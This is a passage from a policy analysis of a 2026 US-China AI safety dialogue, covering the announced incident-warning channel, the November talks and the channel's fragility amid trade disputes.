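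The two announcements, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The main difference is that the White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Both governments promised another round of talks in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

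On 10 November Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

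Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in any major military decision that uses AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

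The follow-up dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Neither government is publicly known to have announced a result or confirmed that the meeting took place. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Agreement on that would help prevent a rogue AI but would not settle what a host state owes its neighbours once one is running.

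Even a basic channel could help early on. An American official could tell China which servers were behind an attack before accusing it publicly, and China could shut them down without appearing to obey an ultimatum. But the announced terms do not oblige the country that receives a warning to investigate, reply or act. The officials running the channel would also have to judge whether a warning was genuine with little shared technical evidence.

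The channel is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal as threats to the improvement in relations. Earlier American talks with China on cybersecurity and with Russia on ransomware both ended when relations worsened. If the AI channel also closed during a trade dispute, the two governments would lose it when they were least inclined to believe each other's public accusations.
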